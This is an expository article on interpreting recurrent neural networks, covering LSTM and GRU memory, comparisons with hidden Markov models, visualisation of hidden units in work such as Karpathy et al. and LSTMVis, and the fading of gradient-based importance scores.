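# Interpreting recurrent neural networks by visualising hidden units and pairing them with transparent models

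## What recurrent networks and hidden Markov models keep in memory

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time, such as the characters of a text, and carries information about what it has read from one step to the next in a vector of numbers called the hidden state. RNNs were the usual neural networks for text and speech before transformers replaced them in most language work. The hidden state is the network's only memory of earlier inputs, but training does not assign a meaning to any of its numbers. Interpreting an RNN means finding out what those numbers track and how the network uses them.

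Researchers have mostly interpreted recurrent networks in two ways. They display the values of individual hidden units, which are the coordinates of the hidden state, alongside the text that produced them, or they pair the network with a transparent model, one simple enough that a person can read its states and rules directly. The transparent model is usually a hidden Markov model (HMM), a probabilistic model of sequences with a few discrete states. In *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) gave health care as one reason for interpreting these networks, because practitioners there hesitate to let an opaque system make crucial decisions.

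### The recurrent update

At step $t$ the network takes the current input vector $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and computes

$$h_t = f(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$$

Here $W$ and $U$ are matrices of learned weights, and $f$ is a squashing function that acts on each coordinate separately. It is usually tanh, which keeps every hidden unit between −1 and 1. Most versions also add a constant vector inside the brackets. Another matrix $V$ turns the hidden state into an output, $y_t = V h_t$.

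The matrices have no time index because the network applies the same weights at every step. Ghojogh and Ghodsi (2023) explain in *Recurrent Neural Networks and Long Short-Term Memory Networks* that a model with a different function for each sequence length would not generalise. Using the same weights throughout also makes the network easier to interpret, since a rule that someone reads off the weights holds at both character 5 and character 5,000, and only the hidden state differs.

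Sharing the weights also means the network can learn almost nothing about distant causes. Training traces the error at a late step back to earlier ones, and each step back multiplies the signal by another derivative. If each derivative is about 0.9, only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of the signal remains after a hundred steps.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in the 1990s, eases this with a second vector, the memory cell $c_t$. Three gates control the cell. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ produces from the current input and the previous hidden state:

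$$i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t), \quad f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t), \quad o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t)$$

$$g_t = \tanh(W_g h_{t-1} + U_g x_t)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication of two vectors. The forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of the proposed new content $g_t$ is added, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state is passed to the hidden state.

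A cell can track parentheses by holding 1 inside them and 0 outside. At an opening parenthesis, the forget gate goes to 0 while the input gate and the new content go to 1, so the cell becomes 1. At an ordinary letter, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell keeps its value however many letters follow. At the closing parenthesis, both gates go to 0 and the cell returns to 0. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, remark that anyone can write down such weights for quoted strings, but nobody had shown that training on real text finds them.

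An LSTM updates its cell state by addition, so an error signal travelling back along the cell state shrinks only by the forget gate and survives where that gate stays near 1. The original LSTM had no forget gate; Gers and colleagues added it in 2000, according to Ghojogh and Ghodsi. Interpreting an LSTM therefore involves two vectors, the cell state and the hidden state $h_t$. When its output gate is closed, a cell can hold a value for many steps without the value showing in $h_t$. In work on LSTMs, "hidden unit" may therefore mean a coordinate of either vector.

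*Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which keeps only one vector in memory, the hidden state. A reset gate controls how much of the old state enters a candidate $\tilde h_t$, and an update gate $z_t$ then blends the old state with the candidate: $h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$. Karpathy and colleagues found that neither the GRU nor the LSTM was consistently better than the other, but both clearly outperformed the plain recurrent network.

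### Predicting the next character

Much of the early interpretation work used networks trained only to predict the next character of a text. The input at each step is a vector with a 1 in the position assigned to the current character and 0 everywhere else. The output has one score per character of the alphabet, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

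Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, uses the word "hello" to illustrate next-letter prediction with an alphabet of h, e, l and o. After the letter h, his untrained network gives the four letters scores of 1.0, 2.2, −3.0 and 4.1. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.84 for o and 0.13 for e, the correct next letter. Training then adjusts every weight slightly to raise the score of e and lower the others. The word also shows why the network needs memory. The correct next letter is l after the first l but o after the second. The input is the same both times, so the difference in prediction must come from the hidden state.

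The usual score for such a model is its predictive log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. The untrained network above scores $\log 0.125 \approx -2.08$ for its first prediction, which is worse than an even guess among four letters ($-1.39$). For a real text, Karpathy and colleagues used *War and Peace*, which contains 87 distinct characters, so an even guess would score −4.47. Their best network reached −1.08, as if it had typically given the right character a probability of 0.34. A model that predicts from counts of strings, using the last 20 characters, reached −1.20.

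Other papers report the same quantity in different forms. With the sign reversed, it is the cross-entropy loss. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write the training loss of language models that predict one token after another in this form. Sutskever, Martens and Hinton (2011), in *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks*, use bits per character, with logarithms to base 2. One unit of natural logarithm is about 1.44 bits.

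### The hidden Markov model

A hidden Markov model describes a process that is always in one of a few states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols. Bechhoefer (2015), in *Hidden Markov models for stochastic thermodynamics*, gives the example of a protein that flips between a folded and an unfolded shape. An experimenter records only whether light scattered from an attached bead is bright or dim. Because scattering is random, the brightness sometimes indicates the wrong shape.

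A hidden Markov model consists of two tables of probabilities and a distribution over the starting state. The transition probability $T_{ij}$ is the chance that a process in state $i$ will be in state $j$ at the next step. The emission probability $E_j(x)$ is the chance that state $j$ emits symbol $x$. Under the model's assumptions, the next state depends only on the current state, and each symbol depends only on the state that emits it.

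An observer who has seen the first $t$ symbols can give each state a probability, $b_t(i) = P(\text{state } i \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$. This list of probabilities is the belief state, and it is all the observer needs to keep. Updating it takes two operations. The observer first works out where the process will be after the next transition, by adding up every way of arriving in state $j$:

$$\hat b_{t+1}(j) = \sum_i b_t(i)\, T_{ij}$$

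The older symbols do not appear in the sum, since by the first assumption they say nothing about the next state once the current one is fixed. Then the new symbol arrives, and Bayes' theorem reweights each state by how readily it emits that symbol:

$$b_{t+1}(j) = \frac{E_j(x_{t+1})\, \hat b_{t+1}(j)}{Z_{t+1}}, \qquad Z_{t+1} = \sum_k E_k(x_{t+1})\, \hat b_{t+1}(k)$$

The divisor $Z_{t+1}$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It also equals $P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$, the model's predicted probability for the next symbol, so summing its logarithm over the sequence gives the predictive log-likelihood that Krakovna and Doshi-Velez use to score their HMMs. Textbooks often present the same recursion as the forward algorithm, which uses unnormalised joint probabilities instead. Dividing these by their total gives what *Modeling dependency between operational risk losses and macroeconomic variables*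 (2026) calls the filtered belief state.

A hidden Markov model with two states, A and B, and two symbols, x and y, is small enough to work through by hand. The process stays in A with probability 0.9 and in B with probability 0.8. State A emits x with probability 0.8, and state B emits it with probability 0.3. The observer starts by assigning each state a probability of 0.5.

- Prediction: A gets $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$, which leaves 0.45 for B.
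- Probability of x: $0.55 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.3 = 0.575$.
- Belief after x arrives: $0.44 / 0.575 \approx 0.765$ for A and $0.135/0.575 \approx 0.235$ for B.

Before the second symbol, the model predicts state A with probability 0.736. If that symbol is y, which the model gives a probability of 0.332, the belief in A drops to about 0.443. The average predictive log-likelihood over the two symbols is then −0.83, the mean of $\log 0.575$ and $\log 0.332$. If x had kept coming instead, the belief in A would have risen towards 0.94 but no higher, because the process might always have switched since the last symbol. Bechhoefer's simulated example has the same kind of limit, at about 0.85.

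### The two memories side by side

Both models keep a vector and update it at every step by applying the same rule to its previous value and the newest symbol. One can even write an HMM as a recurrent network of a special form. The models differ in what the entries of the vector mean. In the example above, 0.765 is the probability that the process is in state A, and the model's tables specify that A emits x four times out of five and lasts ten steps on average. A value of 0.765 in the hidden state of an RNN is the output of a tanh and has no such description. It might track one property of the text, parts of several properties, or nothing that affects the output.

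The states of an HMM do not always have names either. In *Hidden Markov Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) contrast part-of-speech tagging, where the states are tags that people have assigned to a body of text, with the many applications that have no labels. In those applications, an algorithm finds the states, and a person has to name each one afterwards from the symbols it emits and the states it leads to. This is still much easier than naming a hidden unit, because the two tables fully describe what the state does.

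In exchange, the RNN can represent many more states. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, point out that $N$ hidden units can represent $2^N$ different states even if each unit only takes the values 0 and 1. Twenty such units give about a million states, with 400 recurrent weights between them. An HMM with a million states needs a transition table of about a trillion entries. The RNN can also apply what it learns from one history to another. Sutskever and colleagues give the example of the string "ing", which is likely after both "fix" and "break". If the hidden states for the two words share a pattern for "this could be the stem of a verb", the network can apply what it has learned about the ending to both, whereas a Markov model that stores familiar strings in a tree treats the two cases separately.

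In *Scaling Hidden Markov Language Models*, Chiu and Rush (2020) found that a recurrent network predicted the next word of newspaper text better than HMMs did. They measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the negative predictive log-likelihood, which is the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to guess among. An earlier HMM with 900 states had a perplexity of 284.6 on held-out text. Chiu and Rush reduced this to 125.0 by using 32,768 states and several techniques to keep the computation manageable, but a modest two-layer LSTM still did better, at 93.6. They attributed the gap partly to the HMM's strict separation between hidden states and symbols. An RNN has no such separation, which often makes it more accurate but makes it impossible to compute the probability of each hidden state given the text, the quantity that makes an HMM readable.

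### Transparent models and explanations made after training

An HMM with 32,768 states has about a billion possible transitions, too many for anyone to read. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that no family of models is inherently transparent, because a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He distinguishes several meanings of "transparent". A person might be able to carry out the whole computation in reasonable time, as with the two-state example. Each part might have an intuitive meaning, which can be true even of a model too large to work through by hand. Or the training procedure might come with guarantees, such as arriving at a unique solution.

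Lipton contrasts all of these with the post-hoc explanation, which someone produces after training for a model that stays as opaque as before. Examples include a coloured picture of a hidden unit's activity and a simple model fitted to imitate the network. This approach preserves the network's accuracy, but the explanation can be plausible and wrong. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call the difference between the explanation and the real computation a fidelity gap. Madsen and colleagues give the typical case of a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property off a network's internal state. A successful probe shows that the property can be decoded from that state, but not that the network uses it.

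Gao and colleagues propose a test for whether a method makes the model itself interpretable or analyses it from outside. The model itself is interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. An HMM fitted to the hidden states of a trained LSTM is therefore an outside analysis. A hybrid that uses the HMM's state probabilities to help produce the prediction only partly passes, because the LSTM beside the HMM carries information that nobody has labelled. Gao and colleagues count models with such a side channel as interpretable by design, but with some loss of fidelity.

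## Why recurrent networks were interpreted less than convolutional ones

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small learned filters over an input, usually an image, and each filter responds where the input matches its pattern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, in 2014. The early layers detected edges and the deeper ones more complex patterns. A year later, Karpathy and colleagues wrote that few people had tried to understand what LSTMs represent. Most existing studies changed or removed part of the architecture and compared the final test scores, which can show that a gate matters but not what the network uses it for.

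### How large the gap was

*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a 2018 survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, found that most research on visualising neural networks dealt with CNNs and images. Work on recurrent networks had only recently begun. The survey may exaggerate the difference, because its list of prominent venues includes a major computer-vision conference but none devoted to language.

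People who built tools for recurrent networks gave a similar account. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, wrote that the features of RNNs had proved very difficult to interpret, and that earlier work on CNNs had inspired their tool. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, contrasted the success of visualisation on CNNs with the small amount of work on RNNs. Authors presenting a new tool have a reason to understate earlier work, but the survey supports their account.

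Within language research, however, recurrent networks were interpreted more than convolutional ones. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) found less work on CNNs than on other parts of language systems, such as the hidden states and gates of recurrent networks. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) reports that the first workshop on the topic, in October 2018, received 75 submissions. The workshop gave its best-paper award to a study of how a recurrent language model tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

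The claim therefore holds for neural networks as a whole but not for language, and it is easy to overstate. Shahroudnejad (2021), in *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*, says that no earlier review had covered the understanding of RNNs, although Belinkov and Glass had covered much of it three years before. Belinkov and Glass add that language researchers adapted many of their visualisation methods from vision, and some of those methods did not fit text or recurrence well.

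### Finding the input a unit prefers

A researcher can draw the input that makes an image filter respond most strongly. For a first-layer filter, this only requires plotting the weights. AlexNet has 96 first-layer filters, each 11 by 11 pixels with three colour channels, so each can be shown as a small colour picture. Shahroudnejad describes the filter as a template that responds strongly to image patches that look like it, because its response is the inner product of its weights and the patch.

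Deeper filters take the outputs of other filters as their input, so pictures of their weights mean little. For these, researchers start from a blank image $X$ and change its pixels step by step to raise the response $f_i(X)$ of unit $i$, minus a penalty $R(X)$ for looking unnatural:

$$X^* = \arg\max_X \big(f_i(X) - R(X)\big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel. This works for images because pixel values can change by small amounts, but it does not work directly for text because words are discrete.

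In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) tried several ways around this problem on a pair of GRUs that read image captions. One GRU predicted the next word, and the other predicted visual features of the scene. Both received each word as an embedding, a learned vector of 1,024 numbers. Searching directly for the best embeddings gave vectors that were not close to any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest one (1 would mean the same direction).

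The alternative is to search over the words themselves. Each position in the text gets a list of probabilities $q$ over the whole vocabulary, and the network receives the corresponding weighted average of the embeddings. The best list may then be a blend of many words, which is unlike anything the network read in training. To push the search towards single words, Poerner and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax trick:

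$$p = \operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{\log q + g}{\tau}\right)$$

The vector $g$ contains a random number for each word, drawn from a distribution chosen so that taking the largest entry of $p$ samples a word from $q$. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly $p$ spreads its probability. Without the noise, three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keep those probabilities at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 the first word gets 0.994. Gradually lowering the temperature lets the search begin with blends, where gradients are useful, and end close to one word per position.

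In both GRUs, the five-word strings from the Gumbel-softmax search activated hidden and output units more strongly than the best strings found by searching existing text. The simpler gradient searches did worse than the search of existing text. For the output unit that predicts the word "race", the best existing string was "finish line at a horse", with a response of 9.45. The Gumbel-softmax search reached 13.32 with a string that combined horse riding and motorcycles, so the best existing string had not shown that the unit also responds to motorcycles.

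These strings are hard to read, however. One for the picture-predicting GRU was "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich [sic] pizzas". The method is also less useful for single hidden units, because an input can easily push a tanh close to its limit. If many inputs bring a unit close to its maximum, knowing the best one does not help much. Poerner and colleagues therefore measured the average response of groups of hidden units.

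The difficulty comes from text, so networks without recurrence have it too. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) applies preferred-input search to BERT, a transformer, and limits the inputs to one word for simplicity. A continuous input doesn't guarantee a readable result either. Alishahi and colleagues describe an experiment by Krug and Stober on a convolutional speech recogniser, which takes in charts of sound frequencies over time. Krug and Stober searched for preferred inputs, but the patterns they found somewhat interpretable came from averaging the sounds that the network transcribed as the same letter. Image filters were unusually easy to interpret because images are both continuous and familiar to the eye.

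### Units that depend on everything read so far

A first-layer filter in AlexNet responds only to a patch of 121 pixels. Filters in deeper layers cover larger areas, but the architecture fixes those areas in advance. In a recurrent network, a hidden unit at step 500 of a text can depend on all 500 inputs.

Ming and colleagues measured a word's effect as the change it causes in the hidden state, $h_t - h_{t-1}$. The same word can cause different changes depending on the network's previous state. They therefore averaged the change over many contexts, which makes the measure more stable but can hide what a unit does. For example, a unit might be 1 inside quotation marks and 0 outside, in a text that uses the same character to open and close a quotation. That character raises the unit by 1 half the time and lowers it by 1 the other half, so its average effect is zero, even though the unit responds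 to nothing else.

They also found that a word usually changes almost every hidden unit, and that one unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words. Strobelt and colleagues similarly found that single units rarely had a clear meaning in text and biological sequences, apart from a few that tracked quotes, brackets and commas. Their display also became hard to analyse as a whole above about 500 units.

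Strobelt and colleagues got a different result with music. They trained an LSTM on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs and found single units that switched on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved. Both networks were recurrent, so the difference probably comes from the chord data, which had a more regular long-term structure.

Units with several unrelated meanings also occur in other networks, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats them as a major challenge for neural networks in general. Dependence on history is more specific to recurrent networks. A unit in a transformer also depends on earlier words, but the network keeps a separate set of activations for each of them, which a researcher can inspect or replace. In an RNN, the whole history reaches the unit through one vector that the network overwrites at every step.

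### Importance scores that fade

A common way to explain a single prediction is to score each input by how much the output would change if that input changed slightly. For an image classifier, these scores form a heat map over the picture. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues showed in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) that in an LSTM the scores fade for earlier inputs, including some that the network relies on.

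Let $S_c$ be the network's output for class $c$ after $T$ steps. The score $r_t$ of the input at step $t$ is the size of the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to $x_t$, which the chain rule splits into factors:

$$r_t = \left| a \, J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} \, B_t \right|$$

Here $J_i$ is the derivative of the hidden state $h_i$ with respect to $h_{i-1}$. The outer factors $a$ and $B_t$ are the derivatives of $S_c$ with respect to $h_T$ and of $h_t$ with respect to $x_t$. The product has one $J_i$ for each step between the input and the end of the sequence, just as in training. For an LSTM, Ismail and colleagues approximate each $J_i$ by $o_i \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_i)) \odot f_i$. This overstates the fading because it applies the output gate and the slope of the tanh at every step, whereas a signal along the cell state passes through them only once, at the end. Even with the forget gate alone,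 55% of the signal remains after 60 steps if the gate is at 0.99, but only 0.2% if it is at 0.9.

A low score for an early input may also be correct, since the network may have forgotten it. Alishahi and colleagues mention a study by Verwimp and others that used gradients of this kind to measure the memory of an LSTM language model and found that the model retained words for up to 30 steps. To show that the scores are misleading, one needs a case where the network clearly uses an early input.

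Ismail and colleagues built a test case from random noise, with 100 features over 100 time steps. In a block of features and steps, they added 1 to the noise for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, so only that block could reveal the class. They then measured the overlap between the importance scores and the input values on a scale from 0 to 1. Even perfect importance scores would give an overlap well below 1, because the noise outside the block lowers it. For comparison, they trained an LSTM with "input-cell attention", in which the cell receives at each step a learned weighted combination of all the inputs so far. This gives the gradient a direct route from the output to every input.

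| Steps containing the signal | LSTM accuracy | LSTM overlap | Overlap with input-cell attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 0.103 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 0.124 |
| 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 | 0.110 |

The middle row is the best evidence. The LSTM classified almost every example correctly, which it could only do by using steps 30 to 70, yet its scores had no measurable overlap with the input. The first row is weak evidence because the LSTM's accuracy of 53.4% was close to guessing, so it had hardly learned to use the signal.

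In a second experiment, networks were trained to identify a task from brain scans of people who performed it and then rested. Networks trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, so that part of the scan contained no useful information. Even so, more than 70% of the inputs in the LSTM's top tenth by importance came from the rest period. Removing that top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2%, while removing the inputs that the attention version ranked highest lowered it by 6%. The LSTM had therefore been using inputs that its own importance scores ranked too low.

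This problem does come from recurrence, since the chain of derivatives grows with the sequence, while a CNN has the same number of layers for every image. However, it affects only methods that rely on gradients, so it does not affect displays of hidden-unit values. Input-cell attention avoids much of the fading, but it has to be part of the network before training, so it cannot be used to explain an existing ordinary LSTM.

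### Networks that everyone could study

Researchers who interpreted CNNs could work on the same few networks. Shahroudnejad's survey lists AlexNet, VGGNet, ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as the most widely used designs, and most of the visualisation methods it covers start from an already trained network. One group could test a new method on filters that others had already described.

Researchers studying recurrent networks had no such shared network to examine while these methods were developing. Karpathy and colleagues trained dozens of their own networks on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. Strobelt and colleagues trained theirs on newspaper text, chords and artificial strings of parentheses, and Poerner and colleagues rebuilt an existing design and trained it again. Two networks with the same design and data can end up with different hidden units, so a finding about one numbered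 unit is of little use to a group that has trained its own version. Strobelt and colleagues partly solved this by releasing some example models with their tool.

No one seems to have measured how much the lack of shared networks held the field back, but later work on language models fits the explanation. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones in the study of networks' internal mechanisms between 2020 and 2023. Three used versions of GPT-2, a transformer with public weights. Only one entry names a recurrent network, and that work also studied a BERT-based model. Nothing about recurrence prevents people from sharing weights, so this cause was not inherent to recurrent networks.

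### The move to transformers

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. It uses attention weights instead of recurrence to let each position in a text draw on the others. The transformer was still new at the 2018 workshop, where Alishahi and colleagues counted two submissions on its internal workings and remarked that little was known about why it performed so well.

BERT appeared at about the same time, and interpretability researchers quickly turned to transformers. Barez and colleagues write that transformers increased both the need for interpretability research and the opportunity for it, because attention weights gave researchers something new to examine. Others soon disputed whether those weights explain a model's behaviour. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a similar shift among researchers who had first reverse-engineered image networks.

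Karpathy and colleagues noted the lack of work on interpreting LSTMs two years before the transformer existed, so transformers did not cause it. They did make the gap less likely to close, because the most capable language models were no longer recurrent just as more people began studying language models.

CNNs have also received less attention in recent years, and the main contrast is now between transformers and other architectures. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have developed and tested current methods mostly on transformer language models, and large-scale studies of the internal features of modern CNNs remain limited.

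### Work that the comparison leaves out

Recurrent networks also have a longer history of interpretation than the visualisation surveys suggest, beginning well before anyone visualised AlexNet. Elman trained small ones on artificial sentences around 1990. Belinkov and Glass credit him with plotting hidden units over time, grouping words by the hidden states they produce, and finding directions in the hidden state that track whether a sentence is singular or plural. In the 1990s, Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite automata, machines with a limited set of states, from trained recurrent networks.

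Computational neuroscientists have also long trained recurrent networks on laboratory tasks as models of brain circuits. They have analysed these networks through their fixed points, the hidden states that an update leaves unchanged. Hohman and colleagues drew on computer-science journals and conferences, where much of this work would not appear.

Recurrence has since returned to language models in designs such as Mamba and RWKV, which update a hidden state as they read. Barez and colleagues list as open questions how these models store information in that state and how to trace causes through its updates. Researchers have adapted several transformer methods to them with varying success, including steering vectors, which are added to a network's internal activations to change its output. Recurrence itself makes it hard to trace causes through the updates, but the partial success of these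 methods suggests that some of the neglect after 2017 was due to which models people were using.

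## Displaying what hidden units respond to

The most direct way to show what a hidden unit responds to is to colour the text the network read by the unit's value at each point. This requires neither gradients nor a search for the input that activates the unit most. Karpathy and colleagues used this method on LSTMs in 2015, and two interactive tools soon extended it.

### Colouring text by one cell

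To display what a memory cell responds to, a researcher runs a passage through the trained network one character at a time and records the cell's value at each character. The researcher applies tanh to put these values between −1 and 1, then prints the passage with each character coloured on a scale from red at −1 to blue at +1. If the cell tracks quotations, each quotation appears as a block of one colour. The researcher repeats this for other cells and looks for patterns.

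Karpathy and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on one text with little formal structure and one with a great deal. The first was *War and Peace*, which has 3,258,246 characters of almost plain English. The second was the source code of the Linux kernel, which has 6,206,996 characters and strict rules for brackets, indentation and comments. They kept about 300,000 characters of each text for testing. The networks had one, two or three layers, and each layer after the first took the hidden state of the layer below as input. The smallest networks had about 50,000 weights and the largest about 1.3 million, the size of a one-layer LSTM with 512 cells. Two layers did better than one, but a third did not reliably help.

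The coloured cells came from the best LSTM for each text. One cell started each line at a high value and fell steadily until the line break. Another switched on inside quotation marks. In the Linux network, some cells switched on inside comments and strings or inside the parentheses after an "if", and one grew stronger as the indentation deepened.

In one passage, the quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters. Training backpropagated errors through only 100 characters, so no gradient had linked a closing quotation mark to an opening one that far away. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised. This is plausible, since weights that preserve a value across one ordinary letter can do so across the next. They also found that, early in training, the LSTM's predictions were closest first to those of a network given only the last character,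 then to those of networks given the last two, three and four. That fits the idea that memory grows from short spans to longer ones, but it is only weak evidence that the cell could generalise from 100 characters to 230.

Karpathy and colleagues also measured how often each gate was saturated on the test text. They called a gate right-saturated when its value was above 0.9 and left-saturated when it was below 0.1, and they plotted the fraction of time each gate spent in each range. Several forget gates were right-saturated almost all the time, so their cells kept nearly all their contents and added to them. No forget gate was consistently left-saturated, which would have meant that its cell was discarding its previous contents at each step. Gates in the first layer rarely reached either extreme, and the researchers could not explain why. In a three-layer GRU, the first layer barely used its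 previous hidden state.

These plots don't rely on hand-picked examples, but 0.9 is a loose threshold for long memory. A forget gate at exactly 0.9 loses half of a stored value in about seven steps. To keep half of it over 230 characters, the gate would have to stay at about 0.997, unless new input added to it. A right-saturated forget gate may therefore belong to a cell that retains information for a whole paragraph or just a word.

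### Comparing the network with a 20-character memory

The coloured text shows that a cell holds information for a long time, but not that the information improves the predictions. To test whether it does, Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with the string-counting model limited to the last 20 characters, known as a 20-gram model. The table gives the test scores as losses, with the sign reversed, so lower is better.

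| Model | *War and Peace* | Linux code |
|---|---|---|
| 20-gram | 1.195 | 0.889 |
| Best LSTM | 1.082 | 0.840 |
| Best GRU | 1.077 | 0.829 |

Karpathy and colleagues quote 1.077 on the novel and 0.84 on the code as the results of their best recurrent network. The first figure is from a GRU and the second from an LSTM, although a GRU did slightly better than the LSTM on the code. By the quoted figures, the networks typically gave the right character a probability about 12% higher than the 20-gram model did on the novel and 5% higher on the code. The 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes and the largest network 11 megabytes.

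They call this weak evidence that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back. The smoothing method in the 20-gram model was designed for words and may not suit characters. On *War and Peace*, the n-gram model also stopped improving at about seven characters, so the network could have outperformed it just by making better use of a short context.

Predictions of particular characters provide stronger evidence. Line breaks in *War and Peace* come about every 70 characters, and the LSTM predicted them much better than the 20-gram model did. For the Linux code, Karpathy and colleagues grouped closing braces by their distance from the matching opening brace. Up to 20 characters, the LSTM gave the closing brace only a slightly higher probability than the 20-gram model did. At longer distances, the opening brace was out of the 20-gram model's range, and the average probability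 that model gave the closing brace stayed roughly constant. The LSTM's advantage grew up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank, so the LSTM retains information about an open brace, but not indefinitely.

The line-length cell holds exactly the information needed to predict a line break, so it is a good candidate for the cause of the LSTM's advantage at predicting line breaks. The evidence is circumstantial, though. Showing that the prediction depends on the cell would require removing the cell or changing its value.

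### Which cells people notice

Karpathy and colleagues report that several interpretable cells exist and show examples, but they don't give a percentage, the number of cells they inspected or a criterion for calling a cell interpretable. Their paper therefore doesn't support the often repeated figure that about 10% of the cells in such a network are interpretable. The origin of that figure is unclear, and no one can check it without a criterion.

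Someone who looks through several hundred coloured passages will stop at the ones that match a familiar idea, such as a quotation or a comment, so the cells shown in published figures may be unusual. Karpathy and colleagues' error analysis suggests that they are. They counted an error whenever the LSTM gave the correct character a probability below 0.5, which happened for about 140,000 of 330,000 test characters. Their best small LSTM, with a twenty-sixth as many weights, made about 44,000 more errors. Counts of strings of up to nine characters could have fixed about 36,000 of these. The larger network therefore improved mainly on short-range prediction, while the cells in the published examples track long-range structure.

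The LSTM's long-range memory also had a weakness that visualising individual cells would not reveal. If the LSTM failed to predict the letters of a name such as "Mary" the first time, it almost always failed in nearly the same way the next time, even though the name had just appeared. Errors in recently repeated words made up about 6% of all errors. Another 37% came just after a space, a quotation mark or a line break, where the network has to predict the start of a word.

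A label can also be wrong for a cell that looks readable. A cell that is blue inside one quotation might track quotation marks or the informal wording of speech. Checking more passages would distinguish the two, provided that the passages were not chosen to fit the label. One remedy is to fit a decision tree that predicts a unit's value from the preceding characters, as Krakovna and Doshi-Velez did. Another is to search the whole text for places where the same units are active.

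### Searching for passages with the same units on

LSTMVis, a tool that Strobelt and colleagues built, lets users start a search from a phrase instead of a unit. It plots each unit's value as a line across the words. An early version used a grid of colours, but a grid suggests that neighbouring units are related, when their order in the hidden state is arbitrary.

The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold $\ell$. A unit counts as "on" if its value is at least $\ell$ at every word of the phrase. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer units. The user can also require the units to be off just before or after the phrase, which removes those that are also on there. The remaining units form the set $S_1$.

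The tool then looks for other passages with the same units on. For a passage that runs from word $a$ to word $b$, it collects

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

Here $h_{t,c}$ is the value of unit $c$ at word $t$. Passages are ranked by the number of units in both sets, $|S_1 \cap S_2|$, with ties broken by fewer additional units on and by passage length. The user sees the top 50 matches, with annotations such as parts of speech if the data include them.

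This is a better test than one coloured passage because the user does not choose the matches, but the list includes only passages where the units are on. If the user thinks the units mark noun phrases, the 50 matches can show whether other places with these units on are also noun phrases, but not how many noun phrases leave the units off.

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language of digits and parentheses nested up to four levels deep, in which each digit had to match its nesting level. They trained a two-layer LSTM with 300 units per layer on this language. The units changed mostly at parentheses. When the researchers selected the start of a fourth-level section, they found several units that stayed on throughout that level. The search returned other fourth-level sections of various lengths. Because the right answer was known in advance, the result mainly shows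 that the search works.

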